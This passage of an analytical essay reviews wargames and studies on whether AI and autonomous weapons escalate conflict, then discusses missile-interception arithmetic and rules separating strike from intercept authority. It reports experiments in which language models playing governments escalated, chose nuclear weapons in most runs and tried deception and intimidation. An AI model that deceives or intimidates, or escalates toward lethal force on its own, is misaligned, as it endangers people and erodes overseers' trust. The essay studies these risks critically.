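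Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, and the missile defences stopped only some of them. The fleets withdrew, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising attempts to calm a crisis. The players' moves point more clearly to misunderstanding than to speed as the cause of escalation. The Americans couldn't interpret the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that destroying uncrewed craft carried little risk.

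RAND judged escalation least likely where people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which was roughly how Japan and the United States played the wargame. China did the reverse. Human control made the allies safer partners in a crisis, but it also gave China the initiative, and the allies reacted to its choices.

This was a single exploratory game in which people imagined how future machines would behave. Even so, the automatic setting most like present-day missile defence provoked no reaction, and events escalated out of control after attacks on ships, aircraft and a submarine.

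### Later games

In 2023 CSIS, a Washington think tank, complained that nobody had properly tested claims about flash wars. For *Algorithmic Stability*, it recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups faced the same scripted rival, but only one knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy with other measures.

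CSIS inferred that AI is not inherently escalatory, but its experiment cannot support that conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 50 percentage points or more. It also varied what people knew about a rival's AI and did not include an automated weapon firing at anyone.

A game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in late 2025 was closer to air defence. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes how players advised China's president on whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all Chinese ships in the area. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group kept a human in charge of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system nevertheless malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing sailors and bringing the two countries close to war. The designers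 wrote the accident into the story, so the game can't show how likely one is, but it does show how a defensive weapon could start a conflict by hitting a crewed ship.

Other researchers have let language models play governments. Schneider (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, reported that all five models tested showed forms of escalation, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions.

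In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the AI team advising the American side was more cautious than the human team. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the human team. A cautious adviser can therefore end up in a war if the opponent takes caution for weakness, though one game of each kind is very weak evidence.

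The most alarming result came in February 2026 from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave models 30 options, from a ceasefire to all-out nuclear war, in seven scenarios. The models reached for nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, according to Singer (2026) in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Payne (2026) wrote in *Shall we play a game?* that they produced some 760,000 words of reasoning and tried both deception and intimidation.

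In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspected that the rules of such games produce the escalation. They gave their AI players no set goals and let them describe moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They admitted in War on the Rocks that a few runs could not show which change mattered. The game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tests whether the language of a prompt changes a model's choices, supports their suspicion. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game, so a model that launches may simply be playing to win.

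These experiments reveal little about interception, because the models acted as national leaders, not air defence computers. They matter more for strikes, where an officer might ask a model which launcher to hit and when. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform policy or a crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. That standard is sensible, given how much the results change with the rules.

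### Does interception reduce the pressure to strike?

The defence of Israel in April 2024 suggested that interception can ease the pressure to retaliate, and the missiles over Türkiye in March 2026 fit the same argument. An interception can also serve as the response. After the third missile, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, could show resolve without anyone bombing Iran. He called the interceptions "clear proof" that the alliance would defend every inch of its territory, according to Politis' *NATO Recognises Threat From Iran’s Missile Programme, Secretary General Says*.

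This works best when attacks are small or short. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and crews fire two at every missile. If the interceptors fail independently, an attack of 50 missiles uses 100 interceptors, and on average two missiles (4 per cent) get through. Destroying a launcher that could fire five more missiles would save ten interceptors, so the military case for a strike grows stronger with each day of a long attack.

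A shield can also make a first strike more attractive. If a surprise attack destroys 32 of a state's 40 missiles, eight remain for retaliation. With the same interceptors, only about one missile would get through, on average, for every three such retaliations. The threatened state therefore has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, even if its opponent considers the shield purely defensive. Interception most reliably lowers the pressure to retaliate when the adversary believes that no strike will accompany it.

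### Keeping strikes separate

Governments can separate the authority to strike from the authority to intercept. Japan does this by law, and the separation does not hinder its crews when they fire interceptors. The equipment should be separate too, because if one console can release both kinds of weapon, a hurried officer or a software fault could launch a strike in seconds, bypassing the limits set by parliament. South Korea's plan is the hardest to fit into this arrangement because a pre-launch strike may come too late if it waits for long deliberation.

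Limits by zone and target are easier to build into a machine than a limit based on intent. A computer can be programmed not to engage anything on the ground, or anything outside allied airspace and the high seas. The zone limit would have to change for interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch, as planned for the American Golden Dome, because they would often destroy the missiles above the adversary's own territory.

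A duty to notify allies is practical for most strikes because there is time for a telephone call. In notes exchanged in 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before using bases there for combat operations other than Japan's own defence. A secret minute from the same year made an exception for an immediate response to an attack on United Nations forces in Korea. Japan's leaders had therefore consented in advance, without the public's knowledge, to operations that could have drawn their country into a war.

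Japan and South Korea have no such agreement with each other. In 2022 Japan did not specify when it would launch a counterstrike or what it would target, as Lee pointed out in *Japan Approves Revision of Three Major Security Documents*. South Korea's foreign ministry said Japan would need Seoul's consent before striking the Korean peninsula. Japanese officials answered that Japan would decide for itself. Seoul has good reason to demand consent, since North Korea could retaliate against South Korea within minutes. But a veto would give South Korea some control over Japan's defence against missiles, so a promise to warn Seoul before a strike seems more attainable.

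Adversaries can agree on rules too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a game run by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused.

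Crisis hotlines are too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. In the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall in prices, but no one can impose such a pause on two armies. A hotline call can still explain an accident before anyone orders a deliberate reply. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine calls in April 2023. That summer, the American-led United Nations Command could still reach the North Korean army on a separate line, so in a crisis Seoul might have to send its explanation through an ally.
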